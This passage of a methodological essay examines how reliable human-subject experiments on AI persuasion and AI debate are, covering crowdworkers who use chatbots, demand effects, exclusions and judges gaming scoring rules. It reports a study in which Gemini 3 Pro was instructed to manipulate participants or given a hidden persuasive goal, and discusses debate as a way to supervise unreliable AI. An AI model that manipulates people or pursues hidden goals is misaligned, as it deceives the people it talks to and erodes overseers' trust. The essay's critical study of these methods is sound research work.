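Xu and Malkin also recommend attention checks with open-ended answers. Suspected AI users answered even simple checks in a distinctive way, and multiple-choice answers would not show such differences. However, Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used AI, and they developed their criteria for identifying AI use by inspecting the same responses they then classified.

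Prolific offers its own detector for AI-written answers, which monitors more than 15 behaviors, such as pasting and switching tabs. Prolific reports from its own testing that 98.7% of the answers it flagged were AI-assisted, and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine ones. The first figure depends on how common AI use is. If p is the share of answers that are AI-assisted, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine answers that it wrongly flags,

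share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Even if the detector caught every AI-assisted answer, only 63% of its flags would be correct when 1% of answers were assisted, compared with 98.6% when 30% were. A flag is therefore strong evidence in a study that invites AI use, but in an ordinary survey more than a third of the people flagged might not have used AI. Dropping the flagged answers from such a survey does little harm, but refusing to pay the people flagged would be unfair.

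The detector also screens only open-ended questions, so it cannot catch AI help with ratings or multiple-choice answers. Prolific has a separate check for agents, which Bradley says was 100% accurate in internal testing. Prolific pays researchers back double the cost of any submission that this check flags (*What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*). The guarantee gives Prolific a reason to keep out agents it can detect, but researchers get nothing back for agents that the check misses.

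Because a few workers account for most AI use, Sehgal and colleagues suggest combining evidence about each worker across many studies. A platform could do this even if no single answer gave enough reason for suspicion, but a researcher who sees each worker only once could not.

### What AI answers do to an effect

AI answers that do not depend on the treatment can shrink an effect in the same way as random guessing. According to Sehgal and colleagues, a simulation by Asher and colleagues found that 10% AI assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. This is the reduction expected if assisted participants show no effect, since 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36.

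AI can also give the answers a researcher hopes for. Westwood had the agent take part in an experiment on whether people are more willing to attack a country if it is not a democracy. In an earlier study, human support for a strike was about 9 points higher when the country was not a democracy. For the agent, the difference was about 34 points, and it usually guessed the purpose of the experiment correctly. If such agents made up 4% of a sample, they would raise the measured effect from 9 to 10 points.

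Westwood and Frederick project a larger distortion, with an estimate inflated by 2.3 percentage points when 4.4% of responses are AI-assisted. This would require the effect among those responses to be about 52 points larger than among the rest. An AI that strongly favored the expected answer could produce that gap, but it is about twice the 25-point difference between Westwood's agent and people. If 1% of responses were AI-assisted, the same assumptions would give an inflation of about half a point, and the simulation by Asher and colleagues would give an effect of 0.396 instead of 0.40.

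A few AI answers could still matter if the result is close and they all favor the same side. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. Ordinary workers who want to finish quickly have no reason to coordinate their answers.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* compared seven platforms and asked people how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people whom the researchers had met. After the researchers removed everyone who failed an AI test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average among people they had met. Some of the removed participants may have used AI and sincerely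 approved of it. Removing them would make the two groups look more alike without making the sample more representative.

### Judges and persuasion targets who ask a chatbot

A debate judge can paste the speeches into a chatbot and ask it who is right. Suppose that careful judges are 80% accurate after a debate and 70% accurate after a consultancy, that 10% of judges ask a chatbot instead, and that the chatbot is 90% accurate in both conditions. The study would record accuracies of 81% and 72%. This would overstate how well people judge in both formats and reduce the measured benefit of debate from 10 percentage points to 9. If the chatbot were instead more accurate after reading both sides than after reading one, debate could look more helpful to people than it is.

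Several features of the detective study by Liu and colleagues might have encouraged participants to use AI. The study was fairly long and well paid, and Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance in studies like that. It also offered a bonus for the right answer, and its minimum viewing times gave judges a chance to consult a chatbot while they waited. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers does not cover a choice between two suspects, and a chatbot could probably also pass a check on the story.

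Judges' use of chatbots is nevertheless unlikely to explain the main result. If 1% of the judges (about four people) asked a chatbot, and rewriting the speeches reversed its verdict every time, the overall result would move by only 1 point. Liu and colleagues observed an effect of 8.6 points, so at least 8.6% of judges would have had to use AI to produce all of it.

In a persuasion experiment, a participant might let a chatbot write their side of the conversation. They would send many long, relevant messages and seem highly engaged while hardly reading what the persuader wrote. If 1% of participants did this and then repeated their original rating, an effect of 14 points would fall to 13.9. If they all moved their rating by the full 100 points instead, it would rise to 14.9. At the rates found on Prolific, these participants would therefore change the average effect only slightly, but the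 number and length of messages are poor evidence that a particular participant was paying attention.

Researchers could make it harder for judges to use AI by recording tab switches and pasting, or by hiding an instruction in the debate to name a suspect who does not exist. A judge who copied the text into a chatbot might then give that name as the verdict. Hidden text would not work if the judge took a screenshot, and the false name could appear only if judges typed their verdicts.

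Outside experiments, a voter may ask a second chatbot whether the first one's claims are true, and a person overseeing an AI may reasonably do the same. A study that bans chatbots measures unaided judgment, but people may not work that way in practice. An experiment could randomly give some judges an approved chatbot and record what they ask it. If that chatbot is the same model as one of the debaters, it may share the debater's mistakes, and a judge who copies its verdict adds no independent check.

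## Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers who study AI persuasion mostly try to ensure that participants are engaged before the chat begins. They exclude people who do not write a coherent answer to a simple question, then rely on the conversation to hold the remaining participants' attention. An AI's measured effect could therefore come from careful participants changing their minds, careless participants agreeing so that they can finish, or both.

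### A low bar at the start

All 76,977 participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had first passed a short writing test. The test asked for a few sentences on one thing they would change about the world and why, and GPT-4 marked each answer as coherent or incoherent. In the examples included in GPT-4's instructions, "i love dogs and cats" fails because it doesn't answer the question. "I hope we eradicate malaria in the world" passes, although it is only one sentence and gives no reason.

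This test screens out people who type nonsense, and because it comes before random assignment, excluding them doesn't bias the comparison between groups. But a person can pass it in a few seconds and then skim everything that follows. Participants also saw a long paragraph about news sources that told them to ignore the question and select "Television or print news only". Lundmark and colleagues compared types of attention check and found that people who failed this kind responded to experiments about as strongly as people who passed. Passing both tests is therefore weak evidence that someone read the AI's arguments carefully.

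The length of the chats is better evidence of engagement, since participants averaged seven turns when two would have earned the same fee. But the extra time may not have mattered much. Some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of chatting with it, and this moved opinions by 6.1 points when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the message and by 6.9 points when the larger GPT-4.5 did. Conversation added another 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5.

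The message takes 48 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, yet it had about two-thirds of the effect of conversations that lasted about nine minutes. Either a few arguments produce most of the effect, or part of it comes from something other than argument, such as participants learning which answer the researchers seem to want.

Few participants left early. In the last of the three studies, the share of participants with no final rating ranged from 2.0% in the control group to 4.5% among those who talked to xAI's Grok-3. Even if everyone who left Grok-3's chats had moved 20 points away from its position, its effect would have fallen only from about 9 points to 7.7.

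### Paid persuaders, ordinary listeners

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, so they needed people on both sides of the chat to make an effort. They disabled copying and pasting, stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, and ended any chat in which someone was inactive for four minutes. GPT-4 again screened the people being persuaded. Only the persuaders were offered large incentives. Professional canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes, while the people they talked to earned about £12 an hour regardless of their answers.

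The incentives make it unlikely that the AI won because its human rivals weren't trying. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and they moved opinions by 6.9 points. The AI beat them by 5.9 points. Human persuaders also showed no sign of tiring over several chats in a row.

However, participants may have paid less attention to humans than to the AI. Elite debaters took about a minute and a half to send each reply, which is long enough for someone to start reading something else. In the first two studies, people were also more likely to leave a chat with a human than one with an AI, which is consistent with this explanation. The AI's advantage remains under Lee bounds, which account for differences in attrition but not for people who stayed and paid less attention.

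Hackenburg and colleagues partly addressed this with a condition that limited the AI to the debaters' pace and message length. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and coached debaters could now tie with the AI. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their enjoyment fell by about 6.

Hackenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information quickly. The ratings support this interpretation, since boredom alone would probably have lowered ratings of enjoyment at least as much as ratings of learning. But the constraint changed both message length and waiting time, so some of the drop in persuasion could be due to participants paying less attention. Testing one AI that sends long messages slowly and another that sends short messages quickly would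 separate the two explanations.

### Chatting compared with turning over cards

In most of these experiments, the control group chats with an AI about something neutral, so both groups have a similar experience. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group a less similar experience. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with tasks about public policy, investments and food supplements.

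About two-thirds of the participants chatted with the model for at least five turns. For half of them, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, it had a hidden goal to argue for one side but no instruction to manipulate. The remaining third saw six cards with arguments or reviews that favored one side. In the policy task, they had to turn over every card before continuing.

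Turning over a card takes much less engagement than writing a message. One card, about farm subsidies in India, has 54 words. Six cards of that length would take about 80 seconds to read, but a participant could turn them all over without reading any. Five turns of chat would take over six minutes at the pace of the 2025 experiments.

This difference could make a chat look more persuasive even if its arguments were no better. Suppose that the arguments change the minds of 20% of the people who take them in, whether they come from a chat or from cards, and that nobody else changes their mind. If 90% of people take in the chat but only 60% take in the cards, then 18% change their minds after the chat and 12% after the cards. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, and in this example

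odds ratio = (0.18 / 0.82) / (0.12 / 0.88) ≈ 1.6

If the AI was only better at getting people to pay attention, the comparison would make it look considerably more persuasive than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues recognize this possibility and suggest that the AI may have done well on investments because chatting let people engage more deeply with the technical details. On supplements, where the AI did worst, participants found it less engaging and more repetitive. The supplement cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

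The table shows where the three conditions differed significantly.

| Task | Strengthened an existing view | Switched sides | Agreed to a further step | Committed bonus money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chats beat cards | Both chats beat cards | Both chats beat cards | No clear difference |
| Investments | Both chats beat cards, manipulative chat most | Both chats beat cards | No clear difference | Both chats beat cards |
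| Supplements | Non-manipulative chat did worse than cards | Manipulative chat did best | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Comparing the two kinds of chat avoids the problem, because both require the same minimum number of messages. On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% without those instructions. Yet the two chats had similar effects on every outcome in that task. The study's evidence that chats influence people more than cards do is therefore stronger than its evidence that manipulation makes chats more effective. The difference between chats and cards still matters when assessing concerns about chatbots, since holding people's attention may be part of what makes a chatbot persuasive.

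Akbulut and colleagues had invented the non-profits that participants could donate to, so they did not let participants leave the browser window to look them up. This rule also affected what the study measured, because it made it harder to check the model's claims or ask another chatbot, as people can at home.

The bonus choices gave participants a reason not to agree too readily. In the policy task, for example, US participants could give up some or all of a $3 bonus to support a cause that matched their final opinion. The chats changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no clear effect on these donations. The chats did affect what participants did with money in the investment task, where they thought they might profit. This suggests that some of the agreement on policy was shallow, although people can sincerely change their minds about a policy and still want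 to keep their bonus.

### Targets who chose wrongly

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, filtered their data much more strictly. They wanted to know whether OpenAI's o3 model persuades by working out what the other person knows and wants. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The target values some consequences and dislikes others, but doesn't know four of the nine facts about what the proposals would do.

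Persuaders in the game can fail by revealing too much. At first, the target's best option is a proposal the persuader doesn't want. Learning two particular facts would make the persuader's proposal the best one, but learning all four would make a third proposal the best. The persuader must therefore find out what the target cares about and choose which facts to reveal.

In one experiment, Moore and colleagues assigned values to the people who played the target. They kept only 184 of 413 trials with human targets. They dropped 182 because the target's first choice was not the best one under the assigned values.

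It was reasonable to drop trials in which the target's first choice was not the expected one, since someone who already prefers the persuader's proposal does not need persuading. Because the target makes that choice before the persuasion begins, dropping these trials should not favor either AI or human persuaders.

The filter changes whom the result describes. It removed people who misunderstood the rules and people who ignored the assigned values and chose the policy they liked. The remaining targets were mostly people who could apply unfamiliar values to a table of facts and find the best total.

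Participants can also pass the check by guessing. Someone who picks one of three proposals at random fails twice as often as they pass, so if all 182 failures were guesses, about 91 of the 184 remaining trials would be guesses too. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that discarding almost half of a sample does not guarantee that participants were paying attention in the rest.

In another experiment, a computer program played the target and changed its choice only when new facts justified it. When o3 had to discover the program's values and knowledge, it did no better than chance. But with human targets, o3 outperformed human persuaders, and the difference was significant when o3 could see the target's values and knowledge. Moore and colleagues attribute persuaders' success partly to human targets being cooperative and susceptible to rhetoric. If they are right, even people selected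 for making a sensible first choice will sometimes change it without a sufficient reason.

Repeating an analysis with a looser filter is a simple way to test whether the filter matters. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) did this in *Replication of analyses retaining subjects who failed attention checks*, for a study of a chatbot that questions people about their conspiracy beliefs. Their main analysis excluded people who failed attention checks, and an appendix recalculates each central result under a more relaxed rule. Moore and colleagues could not learn as much this way, because keeping every trial would bring back targets who already wanted the persuader's proposal at the start.

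### Agreeing to be helpful

Since people who ignore the chat usually shrink a persuasive effect, a more serious objection is that measured persuasion is a demand effect.

Participants had plenty of clues to what the researchers wanted, such as rating the same policy before and after the chat. After the second rating, the 2025 experiments showed participants both scores and asked them to explain any change. Anyone who then had a second conversation would have had a good idea of what the researchers were measuring. In the 2026 experiments, participants averaged 2.7 conversations each, although Hackenburg and colleagues checked that their results were robust to repeated participation.

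The AI moved opinions by 12.9 points in the 2026 experiments that had a later follow-up. If this whole effect came from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, about a quarter of them would have had to move by 50 points each while nobody else moved.

The differences in persuasiveness between AIs are also evidence against a simple demand effect. Someone who only wants to please the researchers needs to know which side the AI is arguing for. That is equally obvious whether the AI argues well or badly, so the effect should be about the same size for every AI. But in the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

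The strongest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments in which AI models urged people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The second experiment compared eight strategies, all of which pushed for a signature. Their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not statistically significant. Participants in the least effective conditions could see what the AI was urging as clearly as the others could, but they hardly changed their ratings to match.

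These results do not rule out a subtler demand effect, in which people feel more obliged to agree with a partner who has put in more effort. Researchers could measure this by telling a random half of participants that they expect the chat to backfire. If people are trying to be helpful, the AI's effect should be smaller in that half.

### Signatures, donations and clicks

Participants can change a rating without effort or expense, so researchers have also asked them to do things that take some effort or money. In the petition experiments, signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive emails from the campaign. The table gives the effect of a persuasive chat compared with a neutral one.

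| Behavior | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Gave charity money to the group behind the petition instead of an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks to raise money, out of 100 | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

Rushing cannot easily explain these results, because participants could skip the petition and a person in a hurry would be less likely to sign it. The exclusions cannot explain them either. In the first experiment, 73 of the 8,412 people assigned to a condition were excluded for failing an attention check. Even if all 73 had been in the control group and would have signed, including them would reduce the 12.8-point effect by only about 4 points.

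Politeness is harder to rule out as a reason for signing. Entering an email address is an easy way to please the researchers, and they did not store the details that people entered, so some participants may have signed under a false name. The effects were weaker where people had to give up money or work for the cause. The chat raised donations by 8p on average. It added 2.3 clicks in a task that raised 3p for the organization per click, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. These measures are too different to compare exactly, but they suggest that many of the people who signed were only mildly committed.

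A real signature is also poor evidence that a change in someone's rating was sincere. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed attitudes and how many signatures it got (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). Giving people information was among the best ways to change attitudes, but in the second experiment it was the worst way to get signatures.

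These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and eight in the second. If the versions are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate relationship remains possible. But another finding also suggests that the relationship is weak. The chats changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but won extra signatures mainly from people who did. Existing supporters' signatures cannot confirm that other participants really changed their minds.

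The 2026 comparison with canvassers included a similar test with money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 17.2p and professional canvassers increased them by 6.4p. Participants did not know whether their partner was human, and both kinds of partner were raising money for the same charity, so a wish to please the researchers is a poor explanation for the AI's lead.

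It could still explain part of the 17.2p. That amount is less than a minute's pay at £12 an hour, and it came from a bonus rather than from money participants already had. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation consequential but low-stakes.

When questions have correct answers, researchers can pay participants for accuracy, so that agreeing with a wrong answer loses them money. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2026) gave people a quiz with bonuses for correct answers, while an AI or a paid human tried to steer them towards particular answers. When the AI argued for wrong answers, people's accuracy and earnings fell. Participants who agreed with it only to be helpful would have given up money to do so.

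This is good evidence against a demand effect but weaker evidence against satisficing, since trusting a partner who sounds well informed may be the best strategy for someone who can't check the answer.

### What is left after months

Participants who agree just to be helpful have little reason to keep doing so five to ten months later. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 1.9 points of the original 12.9-point effect, or about 15%, remained after that time. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

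Together, the two results suggest that part of the effect fades quickly and part of it lasts. If an effect kept 40% of its size every month, only 1% would be left after five months, which is much less than 15%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and policies. The part that fades quickly could be a demand effect, or real persuasion that people forgot or that later news reversed. The lasting part therefore supports a minimum estimate of how much real persuasion took place, but it does not explain the rest.

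A lasting average effect also doesn't show that most participants were engaged. An effect of 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that a tenth of participants moved by 19 points and the rest went back to their original opinions. The effect may also last because people remember which side they ended up on and try to be consistent. This seems unlikely to explain much after ten months, especially for people who discussed several policies, but it could matter more after one month.

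Some AI conversations seem to have longer-lasting effects. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Writing out the theory may have worked as a demanding engagement test, and it ensured the AI addressed something the person had thought about. But conspiracy beliefs differ from policy opinions in many other ways, so engagement may not be why the effect lasted.

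In a follow-up to the donation experiment about four and a half months later, participants received a new £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more to Save the Children than the control group. If donations had faded as much as attitudes did, the original effect of 17.2p would have shrunk to about 2.5p. An experiment with the original's margin of error, about 6p, would probably have missed an effect that small, so the result is only weak evidence that the original donations were a passing response to being asked.

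## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Experiments with human judges have produced mixed results on whether debate helps people find the right answer. This may be because debate fails with crowdworkers, who want to finish quickly, but works with judges who are motivated to get the answer right.

### Freelancers who could read the story

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long story. For each answer, they saw an argument by a human writer, with short extracts from the story as evidence, followed by a counter-argument. They could also read the story, but had only five minutes for each judgment. In the comparison condition, judges had the story and the extracts but no arguments.

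Reading the arguments did not make judges more accurate. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% after reading both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment with one round of arguments and judges from Mechanical Turk had also found no benefit.

For the two-round experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 32 of 144 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork as judges, based partly on two short pieces of writing, and kept the better-performing half after a pilot. They also paid a bonus that depended on whether the judge's answer was right and how confident the judge was. Judges could abstain, and the researchers wanted them to when they were unsure. The table gives the bonus per question in cents, under the original scheme and a later one.

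| Response | Original: right | Original: wrong | Later: right | Later: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely confident | +60 | −60 | +45 | −55 |
| Moderately confident | +45 | −30 | +40 | −33 |
| Slightly confident | +30 | −5 | +35 | −17 |
| Abstain | +15 | +15 | +20 | +20 |

If p is the chance of being right, a slightly confident answer pays better than abstaining under the original scheme when

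30p − 5(1 − p) > 15

This is true when p is above 57%. But judges were more confident than the researchers expected. Several of the 28 judges who answered a survey after the pilot said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive, or because they thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. Parrish and colleagues then changed the bonuses, which raised the threshold to 71%, and assured judges that they would not lose the work by abstaining often. Abstentions after both rounds of arguments rose from 7% to 22%. Accuracy on the questions judges did answer was 83% with or without arguments, compared with 78% and 81% under the original scheme.

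The new scheme also reduced the reward for careful reading. A judge who could become 80% sure by reading everything would earn 36 cents on average under the original scheme, 21 more than by abstaining immediately. Under the new scheme, the same judge would earn about 25 cents, only 5 more than by abstaining. Judges still answered about four-fifths of the questions, so few judges can have been abstaining just to save time.

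Random guessing is unlikely to explain why the arguments didn't help. Judges who saw the arguments under the original scheme were right on 78% of the questions they answered, so at most about 45% of those answers could have been guesses. Even with that much guessing, a true benefit of 10 percentage points would have appeared as 5 or 6. More likely, judges paid little attention to the arguments. Many told the researchers that they relied on the extracts, which were available in both conditions. That may have been sensible, since they had five minutes and a long story to search.

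### University debaters with a leaderboard

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same dataset, but its judges could not read the story. They saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted from it. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging. They were 12 members of New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument.

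They earned an hourly wage regardless of their results, so they had no financial reason to rush. Leaderboards ranked them by average score, and they learned the right answer after every debate. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. They then gave a probability for each answer, and their score was

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

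A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer a 50% probability would score −1. One more round would be worth its penalty only if it made an undecided judge about 63% sure of an answer. The penalty was meant to keep judges from continuing until they had seen the whole story.

With human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 in those roles, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

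The average score was −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. Judges in those three would have ranked higher by saying 50% and leaving at once. They instead continued for about four rounds on average, so they were not exploiting the scoring rule. They seem to have been trying to answer the question, or to have overestimated how much they would learn from another round.

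Michael and colleagues found that even these judges had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the debates they got wrong. That is about 6% of all debates, compared with about 5% for consultancies. Inattention therefore lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both conditions and had little effect on the comparison. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. The penalty for continuing may have encouraged them to stop early.

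### Seven pilots before the main experiment

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the stories from judges, but used only AI debaters. They recruited 30 people through Pareto, an annotation platform that relies on referrals, and kept 21 after a training phase and a test. They chose judges who agreed with one another and explained their answers well. They deliberately ignored accuracy, because a developer overseeing a very capable AI might not know the right answers. Agreement can be misleading, as the SummEval ratings showed, but the researchers could later check these judges' verdicts against known answers.

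Khan and colleagues spent five weeks on seven pilot experiments with 2,362 judgments, varying the AI models, their instructions and the length of the arguments. One pilot compared arguments of about 100 words with arguments of more than 300. Another gave a consultant twice as many words as each debater, to check that debate's advantage did not come just from giving judges more to read.

Debate did better than consultancy in every experiment that compared them, and the main experiment used 47 new questions. It is therefore less likely that debate came out ahead only because the researchers ran many pilots and chose the version that favored it. In the main experiment's 953 judgments, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

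These judges seem to have worked carefully. Across the whole project they spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, or about nine minutes each, and transcripts in the main experiment had at most 900 words. Khan and colleagues blamed inattention for a quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates, or about 3% of all debates. They much more often blamed a weak case by the honest debater, who had usually chosen poor quotations.

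### COVID-19 claims on Prolific

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had Prolific participants judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half of whom held mainstream views and half of whom were skeptical of vaccines and masks. Judges said whether a claim was true, discussed it with one or two AIs for three rounds, then answered again.

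Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. The advantage of debate was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics, though the latter was not statistically significant.

These figures come from the 448 debates and 448 consultancies that remained after Rahman and colleagues removed incomplete sessions and sessions with abnormally short completion times. They do not report the time limit or how many sessions they removed from either condition. The conditions may have lost different numbers of sessions despite the equal totals, so these late exclusions could have biased the comparison.

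All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average than the full group, and had already practiced on six or seven consultancies.

Selection alone probably explains only part of the 10-point gap. If the 17 judges who were left out did a quarter of the consultancies and guessed every time, the other 51 must have been right in

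(60.0 − 0.25 × 50) / 0.75 ≈ 63.3%

of theirs. Dropping the guessers would then account for about 3 points. The effect of practice is unknown, since nobody did the debates first.

Judges who don't think hard can also make debate look better than consultancy. In the consultancies, judges agreed with the AI in 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% where it was wrong. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right about half the time. A debate has no single adviser to agree with, and a judge who ignored it and kept their first answer would be right 63% of the time. If a fifth of judges took these shortcuts, debate would gain nearly 3 points over consultancy without improving anyone's judgment.

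The change in judges' own answers is more convincing, because it compares the same people before and after the debates. Among judges with mainstream views, debates changed 15.5% of answers from wrong to right and 8.6% from right to wrong. Judges who kept their first answers would have shown no change, and random switching would have made these judges less accurate, since they were right more than half the time to begin with.

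### Detective stories and a 50-cent bonus

In their detective experiment, Liu and colleagues did less to select judges and more to control how they did the task. Participants first had to identify the study's aim in a comprehension check, and anyone who failed twice had to leave without pay. The rest judged a short practice debate and saw an explanation of the right answer before the main debate.

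The minimum viewing times were based on a reading speed of 600 words a minute and totalled 61 to 83 seconds for the whole debate. The researchers later excluded 29 people whose speed was 400 words a minute or more. A judge could therefore stay in the sample after spending only a minute and a half on a short debate or about two minutes on a long one. The story check was also easy. The question was what had happened, with answers such as "A valuable necklace went missing", and the researchers excluded only two people for failing it.

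Judges named the true culprit in about 51% of cases, no better than chance, whether or not the debates used rhetorical tricks. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing as the innocent suspect the one whom readers of the original mystery most often thought guilty. They had also cut the planned bonus from $1 to 50 cents to save money. Because accuracy was so low, judges who read the debates earned almost no more in bonuses than they would have by guessing, although they could not have known that.

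However, the judges did more than guess. Among the 242 who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29% in the four stories, whereas random choices would have been close to 50% in each. Only 17 of the 242 cited a hunch or gave no reason, and most referred to details such as alibis or physical evidence. People who chose to explain their verdicts were probably more engaged than the rest, but the details they cited show that many had read at least part of the debate.

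### Whether the exclusions matter

Liu and colleagues added the reading-speed limit after registering their study plan and applied it after judges had seen the debates. The exclusions could therefore have affected the finding that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 points.

The researchers planned to have 160 judges for debates in which side A used a trick and 160 for debates in which side B did. The final sample had 148 and 149. If the planned numbers took part, the exclusions removed 7.5% and 6.9%, which is almost equal. Of the remaining judges, 66.9% chose side A when it used the trick and 49.7% when side B did, so

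average shift = (66.9 − 49.7) / 2 = 8.6 points

The excluded judges' verdicts can be filled in under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the 23 excluded judges | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Half chose each side | 8.0 points |
| All chose the side with the trick | 11.6 points |
| All chose the side without the trick | 4.4 points |

Even under the least favorable assumption, the shift would be in the same direction, though no longer statistically significant. That assumption is extreme, because people who read too fast have no obvious reason to prefer the plainer argument. The exclusions are therefore unlikely to have created the effect.

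A more important limit on the 8.6-point figure is how the researchers chose the tricks. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side with the trick and moved none away. A debater who used jargon or fallacies without testing them first might have less influence.

### Why the first speaker won

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 61% of the debates. This would happen if about 21% of judges always chose the first speaker and the rest had no preference for either speaker. Those 21% may have read the opening speech and skimmed the other five.

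But the experiment cannot separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the four stories, because the true side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. Liu and colleagues describe this as balanced, but if the evidence were clearer in the stories where the true side spoke first, judges would have done better on those stories regardless of order. Among the judges who gave explanations, the first speaker won clearly in three stories and roughly tied in the fourth. Treating each story as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is far weaker evidence than the reported p < 0.001, which treats each judge as an independent observation.

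The AI judges' verdicts weakly suggest that speaking order affected people's judgments. On the four debates without tricks, six AI models chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so 71% of the time. The evidence in these debates therefore did not obviously favor the first speaker, unless people and AIs find different evidence convincing.

Even a real order effect would not prove that judges were skimming, because someone who reads every speech may still interpret later evidence in light of the first account. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could swap the speaking order within each story and compare fast readers with slow ones. If the first speaker's advantage came mostly from fast readers, shallow reading would be the better explanation. Liu and colleagues have released their data, so others could already make a rough comparison by reading speed.

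### How judges can game the rules

A judge can earn a good score or a full fee without weighing the arguments. The table lists some ways to do this and the rules that made them harder or less profitable.

| Shortcut | Rule that limits it | What a judge could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the story or claim | Michael and colleagues paid the same wage whatever the score | Search to climb the leaderboard |
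| Trust whatever is in quotation marks | Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues marked quotations that matched the story | Accept a real quotation taken out of context |
| Choose the longer argument | Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same limit | Choose the one that seems more detailed |
| Suspect the debater who takes longer to reply | Michael and colleagues showed both speeches at the same time | Nothing, if both always appear together |
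| Guess to save time | Parrish and colleagues deducted money for wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues set minimum viewing times | Abstain, or wait without reading |
| Abstain to be safe | Khan and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues required a choice | Guess |
| Stop after the first round | Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three | Skim the last two |
| Write nothing to the debaters | Rahman and colleagues required at least 50 characters per round | Type any short sentence |

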